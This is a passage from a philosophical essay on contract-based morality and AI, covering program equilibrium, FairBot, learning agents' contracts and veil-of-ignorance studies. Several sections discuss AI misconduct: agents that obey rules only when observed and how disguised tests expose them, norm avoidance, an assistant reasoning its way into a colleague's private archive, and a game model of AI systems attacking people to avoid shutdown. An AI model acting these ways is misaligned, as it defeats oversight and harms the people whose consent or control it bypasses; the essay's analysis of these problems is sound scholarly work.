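The philosopher Peter Danielson was among the first to try this with Gauthier's theory. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he turned Gauthier's dispositions into computer players and entered them in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The players met only once, and each could recognize the other's strategy (Philipps 1994, *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*). Danielson thought cooperation in repeated games was just a form of selfishness, so he wanted a test in which no player had future gains to protect.

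Constrained maximizers are hard to program because each cooperates if she expects her partner to cooperate, but her partner's choice may depend on hers. If two players imitate each other, they could consistently both cooperate or both defect. If one imitates and the other does the opposite, no pair of choices is consistent, and programs that try to work out what to do may run forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson built an approximate constrained maximizer that cooperates with its own copies, but it can't be coherently paired with every other program.

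He also built a rival, the reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in return for cooperation and would defect in return for defection. It therefore exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. With the lighthouse payoffs, the player named in each row gets:

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constrained maximizer | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
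|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer here, and it does better against unconditional cooperators. If unconditional cooperators make up 30 percent of the population, the reciprocal cooperator gains an extra 0.1 per encounter. In Philipps's example, a merchant with Gauthier's disposition charges every customer a fair price, while a reciprocal cooperator charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

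This is a problem for Gauthier, who argues that people should adopt whichever disposition serves them best and that this disposition is a moral one. If some people are unconditionally trusting, the disposition that serves best includes cheating them. Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator, who does cheat them, is a "moral monster". Most people would agree, but a sceptic who has accepted only instrumental rationality has no reason to avoid being one.

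Gauthier could say instead that rational people would never be unconditional cooperators, since constrained maximizers do at least as well against every partner in the table. That is true, but if there are no unconditional cooperators, the two dispositions do equally well, and self-interest gives no reason to prefer the moral one. There will also always be people who can be exploited, such as children and trusting adults.

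Philipps reports that Danielson defended the reciprocal cooperator on evolutionary grounds. Constrained maximizers support unconditional cooperators, who are prey for defectors. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the defectors. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and thinks that if we imagine real people in place of the rabbits, it is plain that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

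The danger to constrained maximizers is also fairly remote in this game. In a population of constrained maximizers and unconditional cooperators, everyone gets 2/3, so the share of unconditional cooperators could grow by chance. A newly arrived defector gets 1 from each unconditional cooperator and 1/3 from each constrained maximizer, so he does better than the residents only if more than half of them are unconditional cooperators. The residents could prevent this by teaching unconditional cooperators to be more careful.

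A designer could also protect trusting people by writing a program that refuses to cooperate with anyone who exploits them. A reciprocal cooperator would get 1/3 from each such protector instead of 2/3, so exploiting trusting people would raise its payoff only if they outnumbered protectors. But a protector also loses 1/3 whenever it refuses to cooperate with a reciprocal cooperator. A designer who cared only about her own payoff would therefore prefer that others write the protectors, which is second-order free riding again.

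### A program that cooperates with its copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a simpler way for programs to recognize one another. Players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose each shipowner submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2/3. An owner who submitted a different program would face one that defects, and so would get at most 1/3.

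Neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The owners don't need an outside enforcer, future dealings or goodwill towards each other.

Perfect detection removes two of the difficulties that Gauthier faced. Sayre-McCord's deceiver benefits from seeming constrained when it isn't, but here a program that seems identical to another is identical to it. Constraint is also advantageous no matter how few other players are constrained, so an agent can be the first to adopt it without losing out.

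It is less clear that this helps Gauthier's argument. He wanted to show that a person who can still default has sufficient reason not to. But the designer makes her only choice when she submits the program, so she has no later chance to default. MacIntosh similarly describes a disposition as a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that conditional strategies are more convincing as answers to a question about design than as advice to someone already playing the game.

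A program's owner may still be tempted to default. Tennenholtz notes that the computer need not have authority to carry out the moves that the programs select. If an owner can ignore his program's instruction to buy oil, he is back in the merchant's position. He could also show his partner one program and run another. Readable code solves the compliance problem only if the program that the partner reads is the one that runs and the owner cannot override its moves.

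Another weakness of the approach in *Program Equilibrium* is that it needs both owners to submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to make the other defect. Two owners who both submit programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the owners still have to coordinate on a better text.

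### Cooperation by proof

If each program instead ran the other to see what it would do, neither would finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs to avoid this. Its program FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

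Two FairBots might seem as likely to defect as to cooperate, since what each does depends on the other. In fact they always cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If *P* has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so *P* will be true.
3. This follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true.
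4. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
5. So *P* has a proof. Each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

The argument assumes an unlimited proof search, but Barasz and colleagues say that a program that checks only proofs up to a certain length will also cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough. The cooperating programs can differ, and can even be written in different programming languages. As long as the arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a later work on agents that read one another's strategies, uses the same reasoning to show that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium.

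Barasz and colleagues nevertheless regard FairBot as flawed, because it cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. It is much like Danielson's moral monster, but has a more rigorous way of identifying which programs it can exploit.

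They defend this with the example of someone who has a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated into something that put her in hospital, but it didn't. We could describe her and the virus as playing a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should reciprocate by going out and spreading it.

We don't owe cooperation to everything that behaves like an unconditional cooperator. The obvious reason is that some of these things, such as a virus, have no welfare to respect, whereas a trusting customer does. PrudentBot's test doesn't distinguish the two, because it depends only on how the other party would act. Better detection doesn't answer Southwood's objection, because even a program that can prove exactly what its partner will do has no reason to spare a partner it can safely cheat.

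Barasz and colleagues say their results don't yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because the setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require impossibly long computations. No program is best against every opponent, since for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

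### Unfair terms that nobody breaks

Even perfect compliance doesn't determine which agreement the parties will comply with. Tennenholtz proves a version of the folk theorem for games played only once: programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. The programs carry out an agreed set of moves if every player submits the right program text, and punish anyone who doesn't.

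If both shipowners submit a program under which B always buys his oil and A buys his with probability 3/5, A can expect 0.8 and B 0.4. These are the same unequal payoffs as in the repeated game, but here the owners don't need to be patient. If A buys with probability 1/2, he can expect 5/6 and B only 1/3, which is no more than B would get without cooperation. This is also an equilibrium, because neither owner can gain by submitting a different program.

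In some games, a player gains more by committing to a threat than by committing to a promise. Philipps describes two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind a dike that needs reinforcing before a storm. Suppose a dry field is worth 3 to each farmer and the work costs 2 in total. If they split the work evenly, each ends up with 2. If one does it alone, he gets 1 and his neighbour gets 3. If neither does it, both get nothing. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

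If A submits a program that stays at home whatever happens, and B can read it, B does best to repair the dike alone. By binding himself, A has pushed all the work onto B. If both submit such programs, the fields flood. Under Gauthier's later test, A should back down once his threat has failed, but a program is more intimidating if it cannot back down.

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like theirs don't settle disputes over terms. They find it harder to imagine three agents who can read one another's code agreeing how to divide a prize by majority. Suppose the prize is 90 and A and B plan to take 45 each. C can offer A 50 and keep 40, which A and C both prefer. B can then make A a better offer, and so on, because under any division some pair could do better together.

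### Contracts between agents that learn

Most modern artificial agents learn their behavior rather than follow a short program that someone wrote by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to get more of them. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested whether selfish learning agents would cooperate if they could make contracts.

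One agent proposes a contract, which specifies transfers of reward between the agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto it. If they all accept, they remain free to act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as the lighthouse game. On the lighthouse scale, the contract makes a lone defector pay 1/2 to the cooperator, which leaves each of them with 1/2. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (2/3 rather than 1/2) or defects (1/2 rather than 1/3). Any payment above 1/3 would have the same effect, and the threshold for the harbour master's fine is also 1/3. Unlike the fine, the payment goes to the injured partner, and nobody pays if both cooperate.

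The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In a prisoner's dilemma for several players, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size. Agents that trained separately, without contracts, did much worse, as did agents that could give each other reward whenever they liked but couldn't commit to doing so. The last result suggests that being able to transfer reward isn't enough unless agents know the transfer will happen.

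In Cleanup, one of the more complicated games, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing. Under the contract, the other agents transfer some of their reward to whoever removes waste. Standard training often failed to find good contracts in larger groups, apparently because the agents had to learn how to act under a contract while also learning which contracts to propose. Christoffersen and colleagues got better results by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then letting them propose and accept their own. They also had to design the range of possible contracts for each game by hand.

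These results show that selfish agents can learn to accept useful terms when compliance is guaranteed. They don't show that such agents would comply otherwise, because in Christoffersen and colleagues' system "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract". The system fills the role of Hobbes's sovereign under ideal conditions, since it enforces every transfer, makes no mistakes and takes nothing for itself.

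The terms may also be very unfair. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium that meets a certain strict condition gives the group the highest possible total reward. But in those equilibria the proposer takes the whole gain, and the others do no better than if they had refused. In the lighthouse game, the proposer could demand 1/3 for signing and end up with 1, leaving his partner with 1/3. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't reliably help, since it can lower the total. A designer who wants fairer results has to limit the payments, which may reduce efficiency, and needs some other basis for deciding what is fair.

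### Promises between language models

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can act by describing their actions in words, might seem better suited to making agreements. Two early experiments, from 2024, put groups of them in social dilemmas. In GovSim, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, agents shared a resource such as a fishery and could talk between harvests. Most of the models tested exhausted the resource, and communication was important where cooperation succeeded. *Artificial Leviathan*, by Gordon Dai and colleagues, placed agents in a version of Hobbes's state of nature, where they robbed one another at first and eventually submitted to a common ruler.

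Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the results provide little evidence about current systems. They are also weak evidence about promise-keeping, because an agent may leave fish in the lake only so that there are fish to catch next month. And a model trained on a great deal of writing about Hobbes may be repeating a familiar story when it submits to a sovereign.

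A better test would repeat Vanberg's experiment with language models, secretly switching partners after the models had exchanged promises. Researchers could also vary whether an agent had reason to think anyone would discover a breach.

Pairing a model with itself wouldn't reproduce Tennenholtz's result. Two copies of a model may have the same weights but different instructions and conversation histories. If one copy acts for a buyer and the other for a seller, neither side can predict what the other's agent will do just from knowing that both agents are the same model.

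### Conduct that nobody observes

FairBot's partners can work out what it will do from a few lines of code. A trained model's conduct depends on an enormous number of learned parameters, and even people with access to them cannot simply read off the model's dispositions. They have to infer these largely from its behavior, so the model is at best translucent in Gauthier's sense.

Training an agent to follow rules can also teach it to get around them. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, and includes cases where an agent itself creates the conditions under which a norm no longer applies. Suppose a rule requires a shipowner's agent to light the lamp unless the oil has spoiled. If the agent gets more reward by saving oil, it might learn to leave the barrel open so that the oil spoils. It would never break the rule, so anyone who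 counted only violations would think it compliant.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the conduct that designers should want. A passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because the street is empty and has no cameras or police. The taxi refuses because the turn is still illegal when nobody is watching. It thus rejects what the ring of Gyges offers, the chance to break rules unseen. But a taxi that obeyed the law only in front of cameras would behave identically on any street that had them.

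Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a taxi is of this second kind. If the taxi can always tell when she is testing it, even a thousand passed tests should leave her estimate at 10 percent, because both kinds of taxi would pass them all. But suppose she disguises the tests well enough that each one has a 5 percent chance of fooling a dishonest taxi into breaking the law. If the tests are independent, a dishonest taxi has about an 8 percent chance of passing fifty of them. After fifty passes, she can lower her estimate to a little under 1 percent.

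Disguised tests are therefore much more informative than open ones, but the calculation depends on how often the disguise works, and an inspector who overestimates this will trust the taxi too much. She also learns only how the taxi responds to temptations like those she has tested. A taxi that refuses to make an illegal turn to save two minutes might still make one for a much larger reward.

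## Contract-based fairness as a source of norms for AI design

An inspector can test whether a robot taxi obeys the law only because legislators have already decided what the law is. On many other questions the law is vague or nonexistent, and a designer has to choose what the machine should do. For example, a home assistant may have information that one member of a household wants to hide from another, or a car may be unable to avoid hitting someone. People disagree about such cases, and the designer's opinion has no special authority over the people who will live with the machine.

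### Why ask what people would agree to?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that designers should look for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair, perhaps for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he thinks they reduce suffering. Gabriel argues against trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if designers found it, they could not persuade everyone of it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose their values on people who reasonably disagree.

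Agreeing that AI should be fair is not enough to settle how to design it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness, but also substantial disagreement about what the principles meant. Someone who thinks fairness only rules out biased procedures will design a different system from someone who thinks it also concerns who gains and who loses.

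Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, hold that developers must be able to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects. They argue that the popular proposals that AI should follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete. "Be helpful", for example, doesn't settle which of two people a home assistant should help. They also think the usual justification for these proposals is of the wrong kind, because it neglects what developers owe to everyone affected. A developer can't justify a product to the people her customers use it on by pointing out that the customers are satisfied. This objection is close to Southwood's complaint about contractarians.

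In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that people's preferences are only evidence of what those standards are. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate the standards. Standards for a role are easier to agree on, because people who disagree about the good life may still agree about what a good assistant does.

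It is less clear how far Rawls's principles of justice apply to such systems. Gabriel argued in a later essay that they apply when society's main institutions use AI. However, *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a dispute about whether those institutions include private companies or only bodies with legal powers of coercion. A program that advises on parole falls under the principles on either view, but a company's hiring program may not.

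### Choosing a principle behind a veil

Experimenters can test Rawls's veil of ignorance fairly easily by hiding from people which position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees in a computer game. The other three players were programs, though in most of the studies participants believed the others were human. Some positions in the group offered much better harvests than others.

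Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could either help the players who started out worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the best positions. Some participants chose before learning their own position and others afterwards.

Suppose the assistant could add 8 trees to the worst-placed player's harvest or 16 to the best-placed player's. Someone with an equal chance of being in each of the four positions can expect 2 extra trees under the first principle and 4 under the second. If she cares only about her average harvest, she will choose the second. But the veil made people more likely to help the worst off in four of the five studies:

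| Study | People recruited | Design | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| **2** | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| **3** | 891 | Game played in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| **4** | 253 | Players knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| **5** | 235 | Neutral labels for the principles | No significant effect |

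An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of those who knew their position chose to help the worst off, about 72 percent of those behind the veil would do so. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates.

In study 5, the experimenters called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and the effect did not appear. The study was small, so this may have been chance. But the word "disadvantaged" in the original description may also have drawn people's attention to fairness, in which case whoever words the options has some influence over what people choose behind the veil. The experimenters also offered only two principles, although earlier experiments had found support for mixed principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the total.

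Weidinger and colleagues argue that concern for fairness explains choices behind the veil better than caution does. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in those choices, and mentions of fairness for 51.2 percent. However, participants mentioned fairness when explaining choices they had already made, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons.

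After the game, participants moved to new positions and said whether they would choose the same principle again. Their answers are evidence of whether people keep a principle once the veil lifts. In study 2, some participants had gained from the principle of helping the worst off but would now do better under the other one. In this group, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Some of the gap must arise because badly placed players who knew their position could choose the principle purely for their own benefit. About a third of those who had chosen it behind the veil still gave it up once it stopped helping them.

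### Approximating a bargain

An AI assistant may have to decide in seconds, without time to consult anyone. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach, using less demanding approximations when time and information are short. Bringing people together to negotiate takes the most resources. A system could instead simulate their negotiation, consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that summarizes earlier agreements.

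Despite the name, the contract in this theory is closer to Gauthier's than to Scanlon's, because self-interested parties enter it for mutual benefit. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement by its Nash product, which is the product of the parties' gains and the quantity that Nash's bargaining solution maximizes. The system then chooses the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses.

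Suppose that applying a rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a bargain takes 5, measured on the same scale as the product of an agreement. In ordinary cases both methods lead to an agreement with a product of 20. In unusual cases the rule forbids something everyone would accept, so the product is 0, while simulating the bargain gives 40. If *p* is the chance that a case is unusual, simulating the bargain is better when 40*p* exceeds the extra effort of 4, which happens when *p* is above 10 percent.

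Subtracting a cost from the product makes the formula depend on the units in which we measure each person's gains. This is a technical flaw, because Nash's solution is attractive partly for not depending on those units. If we use units a tenth the size in a case with two people, the product becomes 100 times larger but the costs become only 10 times larger. The threshold then falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, although nothing about the case has changed.

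Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 stories about AI agents. In one of the harder stories, a project assistant needs an old work email to save a product launch, but the email is in the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away and can't be reached. A successful launch would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and give everyone, including Chloe, two years of job security. When the experimenters told DeepSeek R1 to follow rules, it answered that the assistant should leave the archive alone. When they told it to simulate a bargain, it reasoned that Chloe would probably consent and answered that the assistant should retrieve the email.

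Levine and colleagues count retrieving the email as correct. By their standard, models that simulated bargains were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that followed rules did well on easy stories and worse on hard ones, and models that could choose between the methods fell between the other two in effort and accuracy. But Levine and colleagues had decided the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and they instructed the bargaining models to look for the same thing. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can carry out the procedure, but are little evidence that it gives the right answers.

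### Comparing objections

Scanlon's test compares people's objections to a principle instead of multiplying their gains. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, turn a version of it into a procedure for a computer:

1. List the people whom an action affects and the values at stake for each.
2. Give each person a weight for how strongly the action promotes or violates each value, and discard weights below a threshold.
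3. Build an argument for or against the action from each remaining reason, using rules about who is entitled to raise it.
4. When two arguments conflict, let the one with the greater weight prevail.

In one example, a home robot knows that a man has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell someone else in the house, perhaps his partner. His privacy has a weight of 3, and the other person's autonomy has a weight of 2 because knowing would help them make informed choices. A reason counts if its weight is at least 2, so both count. The man is entitled to object because the information is about him, and his objection outweighs the case for telling, so the robot says nothing. If he had agreed to the disclosure, his objection would lapse. If both weights were 3, neither argument would prevail and the procedure would give no verdict.

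The procedure doesn't add up different people's reasons, so three relatives with weights of 2 would not outweigh the man either. It also lets a user see which reason decided the matter. But the result depends on the weights. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to set them or infer them from context in most cases, and acknowledge that people who set their own could manipulate the outcome. The weights also make the procedure less faithful to Scanlon. An unusually secretive man gets a stronger objection than a relaxed one, whereas Scanlon asks what reasons anyone in that position would have.

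A winner-takes-all comparison may also be unfair to someone whose claim is only slightly weaker. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. If two claims had weights of 3 and 2, a proportional lottery would give the weaker one a 40 percent chance. A lottery would be an absurd way to decide whether to reveal a secret, but it makes more sense for allocating scarce medical appointments. Without a lottery, a patient who just missed the cut-off at one clinic would miss it at every other clinic that used the same scoring program.

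### A car that can't avoid a collision

In "A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles" (2017), Derek Leben applied the veil of ignorance to collisions. He proposed that the car estimate each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre, then choose the manoeuvre that makes the lowest chance as high as possible. He argued that self-interested people would accept this rule if they didn't know which person in the collision they would be.

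Suppose in one collision the car can either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall, endangering its passenger. In another, if the car swerves, it will still hit the pedestrian, slightly less hard, and then hit ten cyclists.

| | Pedestrian's chance of survival | Chance for each other person | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One passenger: brake** | 10% | 95% | 1.05 |
| **One passenger: swerve** | 70% | 60% | 1.30 |
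| **Ten cyclists: brake** | 2% | 99% | 9.92 |
| **Ten cyclists: swerve** | 4% | 5% | 0.54 |

Leben's rule requires the car to swerve in the first collision, because swerving raises the lowest chance of survival from 10 to 60 percent. Most people would probably accept this. But the rule also requires the car to swerve in the second, because this raises the lowest chance, the pedestrian's, from 2 to 4 percent, even though about nine cyclists die who would otherwise have lived.

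Geoff Keeling argues in "Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles" (2018) that the proposal gives too much weight to the worst-off person. The second collision shows the force of this objection. Leben could treat small differences as ties, but he would then need to set a threshold, and the veil of ignorance doesn't provide one.

The veil of ignorance may not support his rule. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving if the car braked and a 5 percent chance if it swerved, so self-interest would lead her to prefer braking. Rawls thought it rational to focus on the worst outcome partly because his parties can't estimate how likely they are to occupy each position. He was also discussing the basic institutions of a society, not a single accident.

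Comparing individual objections gives the right answer here too. The pedestrian can complain that braking lowers his chance of survival by two percentage points, but each cyclist can complain that swerving lowers hers by 94. So Keeling's objection doesn't count against contract-based fairness in general. However, different versions of contract-based fairness still give different answers in some cases. If the car must kill either one person or five, each of the six has the same objection to dying, so comparing objections one at a time gives a tie. Someone behind a veil of ignorance would want the car to spare the five, since this gives her a five in six chance of living.

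### Who still needs a reason to comply?

A manufacturer doesn't have to give a self-driving car a reason to follow the rule she installs. If the car breaks the rule because its training went wrong, she has to repair it. She also largely avoids Murphy's objection that philosophers can't assume people will accept their moral codes, because she can install the same rule in a million cars.

The compliance problem also arises for people who buy self-driving cars. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Respondents wanted others to buy such cars, but for themselves they preferred cars that protected the passengers.

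The choice between impartial cars and cars that favour their owners can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everyone's yearly risk of dying in a collision is 10 in a million when all cars are impartial. An owner who switches to a car that favours her reduces her own risk to 7 in a million, but adds a total of 7 in a million to other people's risks. If everyone switches, each person's risk rises to 14 in a million. All of them therefore have reason to agree on impartial cars, even though each has reason to buy a car that favours her.

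Manufacturers have a similar incentive because they can sell more cars by quietly favouring the buyer. The man who smokes might tell his robot that privacy matters to him more than anything. Anyone who can change the system's rules or give it false information still needs a reason not to, and the system's reliability doesn't provide one.

### Does it matter why a machine behaves well?

If the robot keeps the man's secret, he has what he was entitled to, whether or not the robot cares about him. He may think less of a friend who was discreet only out of self-interest, but he needn't want a household robot to be his friend. If the robot reveals the secret, he can demand an explanation and an apology from the company that made it. The company owes him discretion even if providing it isn't profitable. Southwood's objection therefore applies mainly to the reasons of those who build and deploy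 the system.

The system's own motives, in the thin sense of whatever leads it to act as it does, still matter because they help predict what it will do next. Suppose one robot keeps secrets because its training made it responsive to people's objections, and another does so because users rated discreet answers highly. Like the two kinds of taxi, they will behave alike until the situation changes, for example when they serve guests who enjoy gossip.

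*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that alien or imperfect motives are less dangerous in systems that follow instructions safely than in systems that pursue long-term goals of their own as hard as they can. This seems right for a machine with narrow tasks and close supervision. Motives matter more when the machine must interpret its instructions in situations nobody foresaw. Levine and colleagues give the example of a sign reading "emergency vehicles only". A system that responds only to the words would wrongly turn away an ordinary car carrying medical staff to an emergency, and wrongly admit an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend.

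Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such judgment is part of alignment because general principles rarely settle how they should be applied. Razeghi adds that auditors who assess a fixed set of responses can miss failures that appear only once people are using the model.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, offer some evidence about how training carries over to new cases. They trained versions of a small language model, Mistral 7B, on answers revised to fit one of four written constitutions. Three drew on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics respectively, and the fourth required the model to subordinate itself to humans. Some versions learned from 500 examples covering many kinds of harmful request, and others from 500 about only harassment or only illegal acts.

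The narrowly trained versions still became safer on kinds of request that their training had left out, and they tended to endorse statements that fitted their constitution. But the constitutions that did best on familiar kinds of request did not always do best on unfamiliar ones. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test a contractualist constitution, and a model's agreement with a statement is weak evidence of its motives. Their results nevertheless suggest that a model trained on a fairly chosen principle could behave worse in new situations than one trained on a less fair principle.

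### An agreement nobody made

Chloe never agreed to let the assistant open her archive. The model predicted that she would have agreed, and perhaps she would. But the rule against opening private archives lets each person decide who reads their own, and predicting Chloe's decision doesn't let her make it. The man who weeds a garden without asking makes a similar mistake when he demands payment.

Another of Levine and colleagues' examples is more convincing. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has consented to it. The ban exists to protect the neighbours, who have waived that protection.

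The instructions for simulated bargaining also required models to assume their answer wouldn't set a precedent. This assumption is unrealistic for an assistant that works in thousands of offices, because whatever leads it to open one archive will lead it to open others. If it predicts consent correctly 95 percent of the time, 50 of every 1,000 archives it opens will belong to people who would have refused. Everyone else also loses the assurance that their archive is private. Scanlon's test would count this loss because it compares general principles.

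An employer could avoid much of the difficulty by asking new employees whether an assistant may open their archives in an emergency. Gabriel similarly thinks that, in public decisions, voting and discussion can give principles a legitimacy that justification alone does not, and that systems operating on a national or international scale may need this legitimacy. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that current methods (crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings, and training on a written constitution) do not make a system's morally controversial outputs legitimate when people reasonably disagree.

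### The parties and the baseline

A simulated agreement depends on the choice of parties and no-agreement point, just as Gauthier's bargain does. Suppose a town is considering whether delivery robots may travel fast or only slowly on its pavements. The table shows what three people would gain compared with having no robots:

| | Shopkeeper | Customer | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast robots** | 8 | 5 | −1 |
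| **Slow robots** | 6 | 4 | 1 |

If only the shopkeeper and the customer count, fast robots are better, because their Nash product is 40, compared with 24 for slow robots. If the wheelchair user also counts, she will refuse fast robots because they leave her worse off than having no robots, but all three can accept slow ones.

Now suppose fast robots are already on the pavements, and the designer treats this as the no-agreement point. If the robots were slowed down, the shopkeeper would lose 2 and the customer 1, so both would refuse, although the wheelchair user would gain 2. The same formula applied to the same three people now favours fast robots.

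In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest basing the theory on impartial deliberation. Impartial deliberation would at least require the shopkeeper to consider the wheelchair user's interests, and would make it harder to defend a baseline that exists only because the robots arrived before anyone asked her.

As with Dittmer's veil, someone still has to choose whom to include. Gabriel suggests that people who didn't know their place in the world might not call AI aligned unless it benefited the world's worst-off people. If a company put only its own customers behind the veil, the same reasoning would lead it to look after the worst-off customer.

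## Agreements among developers, states, people and AI systems

The shopkeeper, the customer and the wheelchair user can all object to the delivery robots, but nobody asks the robots to agree to anything. Some legal scholars think more capable AI systems should be able to make agreements with people. Others treat AI systems as tools people use to carry out agreements with one another. Companies and governments also make agreements about how to build AI systems. In each case, it matters who the parties are and what each would lose by breaking the agreement.

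### A bargain between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers AI systems that have goals people don't want, can reason strategically, and are powerful enough that either side could win a conflict. Current law treats such a system as property. Its owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it, because it spends resources on goals the owner doesn't share. The system has reason to disempower people before they can do so.

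Salib and Goldstein treat humanity and AI systems as two players, and count shutting down or retraining a system as an attack on it:

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A treaty not to attack would not help, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

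A legal right not to be shut down is also unreliable. If people go on exploiting AI systems but this right forces them to give up part of the 5,000, the systems must get more than 1,000, or they will do better by attacking. People must keep more than 3,000, or they will do better by leaving the systems alone, in which case the systems will attack. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Whatever the right gives AI systems also comes out of people's share, so people have reason to withdraw the right later.

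Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce trades of this size, and both sides benefit from them. If each side gains 3 from every trade, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

### When the stronger side no longer needs to trade

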